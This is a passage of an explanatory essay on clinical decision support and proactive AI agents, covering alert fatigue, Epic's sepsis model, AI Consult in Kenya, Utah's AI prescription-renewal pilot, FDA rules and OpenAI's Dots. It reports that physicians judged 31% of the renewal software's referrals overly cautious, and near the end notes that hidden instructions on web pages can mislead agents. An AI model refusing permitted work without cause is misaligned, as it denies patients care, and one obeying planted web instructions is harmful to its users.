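A larger review, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), did not confirm it. Across 162 randomized trials published up to January 2010, automatic advice did not predict success. Advice that appeared inside an electronic record or ordering system was less likely to work than advice delivered in other ways, the opposite of the 2005 review's finding. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that clinicians pay less attention to a prompt when it is one of many. In 2003, an automatic reminder may have been the only one a doctor saw that day.

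Both reviews found that systems did better if clinicians had to give a reason for rejecting the advice. In the 2013 review, this requirement raised the odds of success about elevenfold, with a plausible range of 2 to 64 times. Trials run by a system's own developers were also more likely to report success.

Success usually meant that clinicians did something differently, such as ordering a recommended test. In the wider set of reviews that Roshanov and colleagues drew their trials from, 52–64% of studies found that care improved, but only 15–31% of those that measured patients' health found that it improved.

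### How often clinicians reject alerts

Clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts in some of the studies that Roshanov and colleagues cite. The most common reason is alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts unread after receiving too many that are irrelevant, trivial or repeated. One group estimated that hospitals could drop up to a third of the alerts that interrupt doctors about drug interactions.

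An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes. A doctor may rightly override a warning that two drugs interact because the patient has taken both safely for years. Someone has to review the cases to separate these decisions from careless ones.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, they would still include 521 (65%) of the 805 in which clinicians rejected some or all of it.

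So clinicians also ignore good alerts, and poor alerts can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers worked from written records without seeing the patients, so they may have missed good reasons for ignoring the advice.

Designers can make alerts harder to override, but this has caused harm. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. To prescribe both, a doctor had to either certify that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or call the pharmacist. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when pharmacists phoned them with the same advice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two the warfarin.

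### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released a model that continually recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the sepsis model in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them involving sepsis, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood research institute. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to the first alert about each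 patient, they would have had to check eight patients to find one case.

Epic reported better figures, partly because it tested the model on an easier task. It counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so an alert could count as a success even if doctors already suspected sepsis. When the Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76–83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and arrived at 65%.

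Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | Version 2, three other systems |
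|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Visits flagged | 18% | About 19% | About 5–15% |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 12% | 13% | 20–26% |

The shares of patients flagged by version 2 are calculated from the published accuracy figures. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different patients, so the comparison is approximate. At Michigan, the new version seems to flag about the same share of patients as the old one but catch nearly twice the share of sepsis cases. The share of alerts that were correct hardly changed there because sepsis was rarer in the second study.

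The table counts each patient once, but both versions recalculate the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

These shares of correct alerts are close to the 15% for the imaginary face-recognition camera in the previous section. But a false sepsis alert mainly takes a few minutes of a nurse's time at the bedside, although it can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, whereas a false alert about a passer-by can lead to a stop by armed police. A hospital can therefore reasonably accept a proportion of false alerts that would be hard to defend for a street camera, as long as staff keep responding to alerts.

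By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

### Electrocardiogram alerts and TREWS

The strongest evidence that an unrequested alert can save lives comes from two hospitals in Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 15,965 patients to an alert group or to usual care. They used a model to predict who was at high risk of dying from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. If a patient in the alert group had a high-risk reading, the physician received a warning message.

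Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the difference was among patients with high-risk readings, who also received more intensive care. Patients were assigned to the groups at random, so the result supports a causal claim. But this is only one trial, and its margin of error ran from a 1% to a 30% reduction in the risk of death. The researchers do not know exactly how the alerts prevented deaths, and several of them may profit from sales of the software.

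Trials like this are rare. When this one appeared, the cardiologist Eric Topol noted that none of the 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI had made reducing deaths its main aim. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, found no other randomized trial whose main result was a reduction in deaths.

Electrocardiogram alerts for other purposes have had mixed results. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarizes a trial of 43,234 patients in which alerts about a serious type of heart attack cut emergency patients' typical wait for a procedure to reopen the artery from 96 minutes to 82. But *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial of alerts about hearts that pump weakly, found no overall difference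 in deaths. About 17% of patients in each group had a heart ultrasound, the usual next step, so the alerts don't seem to have changed what doctors did.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals in one study. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers found that those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in the hospital than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

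This is an association, and it concerns clinicians' response to the alert more than the alert itself. Every patient in the comparison had set off an alert, so the study cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians may also have confirmed alerts faster on well-staffed wards, or for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize and treat. The finding still suggests that a hospital should track how quickly staff respond to alerts, as well as how accurate the alerts are.

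### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult has existed in two versions, one that gives clinicians feedback when they ask for it and one that gives it unasked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda introduced the on-request version first, in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button to get feedback from a language model, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

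The second version, from January 2025, works in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field in the patient's record and moves on, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which replies with one of three signals:

- **Green:** a check mark, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

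A clinician who has acknowledged a red alert can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in a study of 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

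Random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused this difference, but the raters saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Patients reported similar recoveries in both groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A separate randomized trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

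The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. It did find better records, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, and no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. Few treatments failed in either group, so there was little room for better plans to improve outcomes within two weeks.

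### Threshold, timing, recipient and response

These systems differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove which feature caused their different results. Penda's records are more informative because its staff changed the design as they went and noted what happened.

**Threshold.** The Taiwanese system sent an alert when a patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of the general population, which was true of about 10% of patients in the two hospitals. AI Consult interrupted much more often. When the 2025 study began, the first check of at least one part of the record produced a red signal in 45% of visits to clinicians with the tool. An alert can be common and still useful if it is usually right. When the final signal on a treatment was red, the physician raters found an error 68% of the time.

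Early versions of Penda's system sent red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinicians' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. The raters also found an error in 34% of treatments that ended on green, and a clinician who treats the green check mark as approval will miss these errors.

Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Running the check when the clinician finished each field solved this, until heavy use slowed the system and the advice began arriving late again. Engineers then cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

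To be useful, a sepsis alert has to arrive before clinicians recognize the problem themselves. Correct alerts from the second Epic model typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the hospital.

Alerts differ in who receives them. In Taiwan, the warning went to the physician responsible for the patient, and AI Consult's pop-up appears to the person writing the notes. Either can act without passing the message on. But in Denise Green's case, the officers who received the alert passed it on, and nobody compared the two license plates. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems were more likely to succeed if they advised patients as well as clinicians.

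Making clinicians acknowledge an alert achieved little by itself. In the first month of Penda's study, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues who didn't. Penda could compare the two groups because it also ran the software silently for the second group and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

Penda then coached its clinicians and told each one how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Penda had fixed the slow responses around the same time, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason clinicians fully followed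 only a fifth of the red alerts the panel reviewed.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. By the end of the 2025 study, the share of visits that produced a red signal at the first check had dropped from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others.

### Defending the decision to ignore an alert

Clinicians who use these systems still decide on treatment, but they no longer decide when to consult the software. At Penda, AI Consult runs every time a clinical officer moves on from an important field, whether or not the officer wants advice. Penda's managers gave it standing authorization to do this when they switched it on and set its thresholds.

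An alert can also require clinicians to explain why they did not act, whereas FBI staff must write down why they want to search for an American's messages before they look. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes a trial called EAGLE, in which clinicians received an email suggesting a heart ultrasound for certain patients. If they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for rejecting the suggestion, they received follow-up emails.

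Designers have a good reason to make clinicians explain why they reject an alert, since the reviews show that alerts work better with this requirement. But it also makes accepting the advice easier than rejecting it, even when the clinician is right to reject it. The warfarin trial shows how that can hurt patients.

An ignored alert may also matter in a malpractice case, where the usual question is whether the clinician provided the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have. A logged alert is evidence that the clinician was warned. As these tools spread, people may also come to expect a competent clinician to have one and take its alerts seriously. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the 2025 results had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". He was talking about the company's own expectations, but courts often look at what is normal in the profession.

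Ignoring an alert should count more against a clinician when such alerts are more often right. At Michigan, about seven in eight patients flagged by the first Epic model did not have sepsis, so a doctor who dismissed one alert after a quick look at the patient may have acted reasonably. Dismissing a red alert from AI Consult about a treatment is harder to defend. But following every alert is not a safe defense either, because the Kenyan reviewers judged the advice in about 4% of the red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If a hospital sets the threshold so low that staff stop reading alerts, it should share the blame when they miss a real case.

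Penda already asks these questions when something goes wrong. For patients whose clinician had AI Consult, its reviewers checked whether an alert could have prevented the harm if the clinician had seen or acted on it. For the other patients, they checked the alerts that the software had recorded but not shown. Those clinicians never saw the alerts, so any complaint would have to be directed at the clinic that chose not to show them.

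## Who ordered the test when software checks every patient?

An alert from Penda's AI Consult is about a patient a clinician is already treating, and the clinician still decides what to order. Other medical software works without a new order. Some searches for diseases no doctor asked about, and some changes or continues a treatment by itself.

### The medical order

A medical order is a licensed clinician's instruction to give one patient a particular test, drug or treatment. It is a form of per-decision authorization. The clinician has a reason for the order, signs it, receives the result and is responsible for what happens next. Laboratories and pharmacies normally won't proceed without an order.

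Medicare, the US insurance program for older and disabled people, applies the same idea in its payment rules. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 410.32, requires the physician who orders a diagnostic test to be treating the patient for a specific medical problem and to use the result in managing it. With a few exceptions, such as screening mammograms, Medicare does not pay for tests that don't meet this requirement. An order therefore also determines who receives the result and whether an insurer pays, and both can become unclear when software checks every patient.

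### Opportunistic screening

Opportunistic screening means taking a scan that a doctor ordered for one reason and checking it for other diseases. Radiologists have always reported unexpected things they happen to notice. AI can search every scan, including those stored for years, for the same conditions.

A randomized trial at Stanford, *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (2023) by Alexander Sandhu and colleagues, shows what happens to one such finding:

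1. A doctor orders a chest scan for some other purpose.
2. Later, an algorithm searches the stored scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease.
3. A radiologist checks the finding.
4. The patient and their primary care clinician receive a message with a picture of the calcium and the guidelines on statins, which lower cholesterol.
5. Together they decide whether the patient should take a statin or have more tests.

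The trial included 173 patients who had no diagnosed heart disease and had never had a statin prescription. The researchers sent messages about half of them. Within six months, 51% of that half had a statin prescription, compared with 7% of the others. Further heart tests were also more common among the patients the messages were about (15% against 2%). The trial was too small and short to show whether the messages prevented heart attacks, so nobody knows how many of the extra tests were worth having.

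The patients had agreed to a chest scan, but the hospital decided to search it for heart disease. Many people would be glad of the warning, but some might prefer not to know, and patients can't decline a search they haven't heard about.

It is also unclear who has to act on the software's finding. The doctor who ordered the scan may work in an emergency department and never see the patient again, while the primary care clinician receives a result from a test they didn't order. Stanford dealt with this by choosing the recipients in advance. A clinician still orders any follow-up heart test in the usual way, but does so because of the software's finding. The patient and their insurer normally share the cost of that test, although neither asked for the software's search.

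The yield can be very low when the disease is rare. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that a hospital in Ningbo, China, had used an AI tool called PANDA to check more than 180,000 scans for pancreatic cancer. It helped doctors find about two dozen cases, or roughly one for every 7,500 scans. Fourteen were at an early stage, which matters because surgeons can rarely remove this cancer by the time it causes symptoms. Without a comparison group, though, these figures can't show how many patients lived longer as a result.

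Most evidence on unnecessary follow-up comes from findings that people made. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (2018), a review by Jack O'Sullivan and colleagues, found that more than a third of chest CT scans showed something unexpected. The share of such findings that turned out to be cancer ranged from under 5% in the brain and adrenal glands to 42% in the breast. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (2019), a survey of US physicians by Ishani Ganguli and colleagues, 68% said that tests following an incidental finding had ever caused their patients psychological harm, 58% reported financial strain, and about 16% reported physical harm. These figures don't measure how often such harm occurs.

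Software that checks every patient could produce many more of these findings. A hospital can limit the damage by searching only for conditions that have an agreed treatment and a clear threshold for starting it. Coronary calcium nearly meets these criteria, while a small lump in an adrenal gland usually does not.

### Standing orders

Medicine used standing orders long before AI. A standing order lets nurses or other staff treat any patient who meets written criteria, without a new order for each one. For example, it might let them give a flu vaccine to everyone over a certain age. It typically specifies the dose, who is eligible, who is not (such as people with an allergy) and when staff must call a doctor.

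Another federal regulation, 42 CFR 482.24, sets conditions for standing orders in hospitals that treat Medicare patients. The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve each order and review it regularly to make sure it is still useful and safe. Each order must also follow nationally recognized guidelines. A standing order lets staff act without a clinician first deciding for each patient, but a practitioner responsible for the patient must promptly sign each use in the patient's record.

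A standing order can work better than an alert. In *Inpatient Computer-Based Standing Orders vs Physician Reminders* (2004), Paul Dexter and colleagues had a hospital computer identify patients due for vaccines. For some, the computer reminded the physician, and for others it issued a standing order that let a nurse give the vaccine directly. Nurses with standing orders gave the flu vaccine to 42% of eligible patients, compared with 30% when physicians received reminders. For the pneumonia vaccine, the figures were 51% and 31%.

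The computer found the patients in the same way for both groups, so the gain came from removing the physician's decision. This is good evidence for standing orders where the criteria are simple and the treatment carries little risk. However, a nurse also met each patient before giving the vaccine and could notice something the criteria had missed, whereas software that carries out a standing order by itself has no one at the bedside to do this.

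### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to a pump. The sensor typically takes a reading every five minutes, software predicts the coming glucose level, and the pump gives more or less insulin. That is 288 readings a day, too many for a clinician to respond to one by one.

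The clinician instead prescribes the system and helps set it up. The settings usually include a background rate of insulin and the amount of insulin the person needs for a given amount of carbohydrate. The software adjusts doses within limits, and most users still tell it when they are about to eat.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), by Sue Brown and colleagues, tested one such system in 168 people. Those who used it increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, a gain of nearly two and a half hours a day. The comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without the automatic link, stayed at 59%.

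Insulin can kill, but its dosing suits software because the software has a single number to control and a poor dose shows up in the next few readings. Few other treatments give such quick feedback. The person wearing the pump can also see those readings and step in.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing whether software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. The patient starts the process by asking for a refill, so the use is query-driven, but the pilot aims to remove the clinician's separate decision to permit it. A mistaken renewal may not be noticed for months, if at all.

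The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks these details against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that patients paid $4 per renewal.

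The software may renew a prescription only for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed clinician wrote the original. It cannot start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs and excludes all controlled substances, a legal category that covers most drugs with a risk of abuse. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. The list still includes serious medicines, such as blood thinners, antidepressants and heart drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

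Physician review decreases in three phases under the signed agreement:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move to the second phase. The change is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about antidepressants.

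Even so, 250 cases are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If one renewal in 200 were seriously wrong, there would be about a 29% chance that a group of 250 contained none. Reviewing another 1,000 in the second phase would cut the chance of missing the problem to below 1%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes that phase as a check of only 10% of cases. If reviewers checked only 100 of the 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious error would be about 61%.

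The first five months of data appeared in May 2026, while physicians were still reviewing every case. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious.

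The 97% figure is generous because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, so a second opinion could only raise it. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the software had collected, so they could easily have missed a symptom it never asked about. Doctronic's co-founder also said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients whom the software wrongly turned away, but the earlier agreement rates would then apply to a different version.

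*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that Utah officials prepared for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This counts in the pilot's favor, because some disagreement would occur with any reviewer. The state has also begun an independent evaluation.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found vulnerabilities, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The physicians' review probably prevented some mistakes, so the lack of serious incident reports in this phase cannot show how the software would perform without that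 review.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the five-member board overseeing the program consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out in its reply to the licensing board that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the immediate concern but not the one about later phases. The office has since set up a working group with the licensing board.

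The American College of Physicians objected in June that renewals are often less routine than they look. When a patient requests more pills, the doctor may discover that the patient is getting worse or has missed a blood test. Doctronic says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, which suggests that many miss this opportunity. Both claims can be true. Whether the software is safer than current practice depends on how carefully doctors now handle renewals, and the pilot has no comparison group to show this.

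But doctors who renew a prescription can usually open the patient's record. In May the state considered requiring Doctronic to have access to those records too, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The slides for the medical board list "improved" requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription renewal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, that physician approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software. The second route resembles a standing order, but the hospital rule requires a clinician responsible for the patient to sign each use. The physician named on a Utah renewal may know nothing about the case.

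Under the agreement, the state's licensing division also promises not to discipline a physician whose only reliance on the software is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own funds. So someone will probably pay if a renewal causes harm, but the physician's signature no longer shows that a doctor thought about the patient. The state could partly fix this by printing on each renewal whether a physician reviewed it. The agreement already requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system.

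The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it. That month Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company in the state's program, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it without the earlier prescription that Doctronic's software requires. At first, two physicians must approve every Nolla prescription. Before physicians can review prescriptions after they are issued instead, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and always stop when a safety rule applies.

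### What US device law regulates

Utah could waive only its own rules on who may prescribe. Whether medical software counts as a device is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator. Devices can need FDA clearance or approval before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the definition of a device, provided that it meets all four of these conditions:

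1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

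The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The previous version, from 2022, listed stroke and sepsis alarms as examples of devices.

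The January 2026 revision changed less than its publicity suggested. The FDA had earlier excluded urgent decisions under the third condition, and critics objected that Congress had written no such limit there. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved the limit to the fourth condition, where it has the same effect. The FDA still has not defined how urgent a decision must be for the limit to apply.

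The larger change concerns software that recommends one option instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device because it seemed to direct the clinician's judgment. The agency now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It takes the same approach to some risk scores (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Developers no longer have to invent alternatives that no doctor would choose, but a clinician who sees a single answer may be less likely to question it.

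The FDA's examples show that it matters little who starts a use.

| Software | What starts it | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction lookup | A clinician enters the drugs | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Warning that a drug is unsafe for this patient | The software detects a conflict | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| Long-term risk score for heart disease | Either | No enforcement if it meets the other conditions |
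| Risk score for a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Either | Device |
| Analysis of a CT scan | Either | Device |
| Software that doses insulin from continuous glucose readings | The readings | Device |

The first two rows are treated the same, though one is query-driven and the other push-driven. The two risk scores differ only in how soon the danger would occur, and so in how much time a clinician has to think.

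The law therefore comes closer to tracking whether a clinician can check the output, but imperfectly. Any software that analyzes a medical image is a device, even if a radiologist could confirm its finding at a glance. The fourth condition also depends on what the software enables clinicians to do, not on what they actually do, so a clearly explained warning can qualify for the exemption even in a hospital where alert fatigue means hardly anyone reads it.

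Software that searches old scans for calcium is a device, so the FDA can review whether it reads them accurately. But the FDA does not decide who should receive the finding or who should pay for the next test, which a medical order used to settle.

Utah's pilot fits the exemption worst of all. Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist receives a finished prescription without any clinician first receiving a recommendation. Under the FDA's interpretation, software that replaces a professional's judgment fails the third condition. Yet Covington found nothing in the new guidance about AI-generated renewals, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signaled it does not plan to intervene. For now, the main limits on the software are those Utah and Doctronic agreed to.

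## What does a user authorize when an AI agent starts work by itself?

In Utah's prescription pilot, the software does nothing until a patient asks for a refill. A proactive agent is an AI agent that decides for itself when to start work or offer help. Its user gives it standing authorization by connecting accounts and choosing settings, and the agent then has to estimate what the user would want done and when.

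### How a proactive agent runs

OpenAI's Dots are agents of this kind. An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* concerns someone who bought a TV a few weeks ago. The person's dot notices that the TV is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the store matches lower prices, and starts a refund request once the person approves. A job like this has roughly five steps:

1. A timer or an event, such as a new email or a price change, wakes the agent.
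2. The agent reads whatever seems relevant, such as the receipt, the store's website and its notes on the user.
3. It judges whether the user would want help, and whether this is a good moment.
4. It stays silent, asks a question, suggests something or acts.
5. It records how the user responded and adjusts its later guesses.

The agent should stay silent far more often than it offers help, because most emails and web pages call for none. This creates the same base-rate problem as a street camera. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 moments, and the user would welcome help in five of them. If it offers help in 90% of those five and in 1% of the rest, it makes about 14 offers, and the user wants four or five of them.

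*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) distinguishes three things that can start the search for useful work: a request the user has already made, an outside event, and the agent's own review of the situation. Work that starts on a timer can leave more or less for the agent to decide. A user who says "Send me the forecast at seven" has chosen both the time and the action. A user who says "Check my inbox every half hour and deal with anything urgent" has chosen only when the agent looks, and the agent decides whether to act, on which message and how far to go. A log that lists "timer" as the trigger therefore does not show whether the user or the agent chose the action.

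Tang and colleagues formally define a proactive decision by four conditions. The agent must add something that the user's instruction did not already settle, such as the moment, a new goal or a commitment to an outside action. It must be free to stay silent or do something else. It must choose based on its beliefs about the user's aims and the likely consequences, and the choice must serve a benefit that the user endorses or shares. The definition is relative to the instruction, so an agent can make a proactive decision in the middle of a requested task, for example by stopping to clarify what the user meant. Sending the forecast at seven or choosing the wording of a requested email doesn't count.

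*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls the third step the "activation problem". In its main example, a personal agent receives three signals at nearly the same time: an urgent warning from the user's workplace, several messages from relatives about something at a child's school, and a sign that the user has been sitting still for hours. The work warning should come first. But if one of the relatives' messages said the user's child was injured and on the way to hospital, the warning should wait or go to a colleague. The agent could notice all three signals and still interrupt with the wrong one, and a user would struggle to write a rule beforehand that puts them in the right order.

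### What people agree to when they set up a dot

A dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on its own initiative, depending on which accounts and services the user opens to it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, 2026, in *Introducing dots*, three weeks after Meta released a similar agent, Muse (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*). Dots first required a $100-a-month ChatGPT plan, but a $20 plan has been enough since December 2.

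Authorization starts when the user connects those accounts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory, so things a user mentioned while asking about something else can affect what the dot decides to do. Users also give it goals, choose what it may do on its own, and can pause it at any time. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), they can also write custom rules, and there is a separate check before a dot acts.

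Some actions need further approval at the time. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that users must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's Wallet feature. A dot also needs approval to sign in to a website with a saved password, but according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), it then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A user who approves a sign-in so that the dot can check a delivery therefore also leaves it signed in for any work it starts there by itself the next day.

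The password manager 1Password can sign a dot in without showing the password to the AI model. This protects the password but does not limit what the dot can do once signed in. OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but do not remove it. That risk matters more for an agent that reads unasked, because it may come across a stranger's text while nobody is watching.

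At work, someone other than the dot's user may set its limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes describe permission settings that let administrators decide when ChatGPT must ask before using a connected app. These settings have been available since June 2026, before Dots existed. By default, ChatGPT can read from the app without asking, but it must ask before an action that could have important effects outside ChatGPT, reveal sensitive information or be hard to reverse. Since November 18, Dots have been available to eligible organizations unless an administrator opts out.

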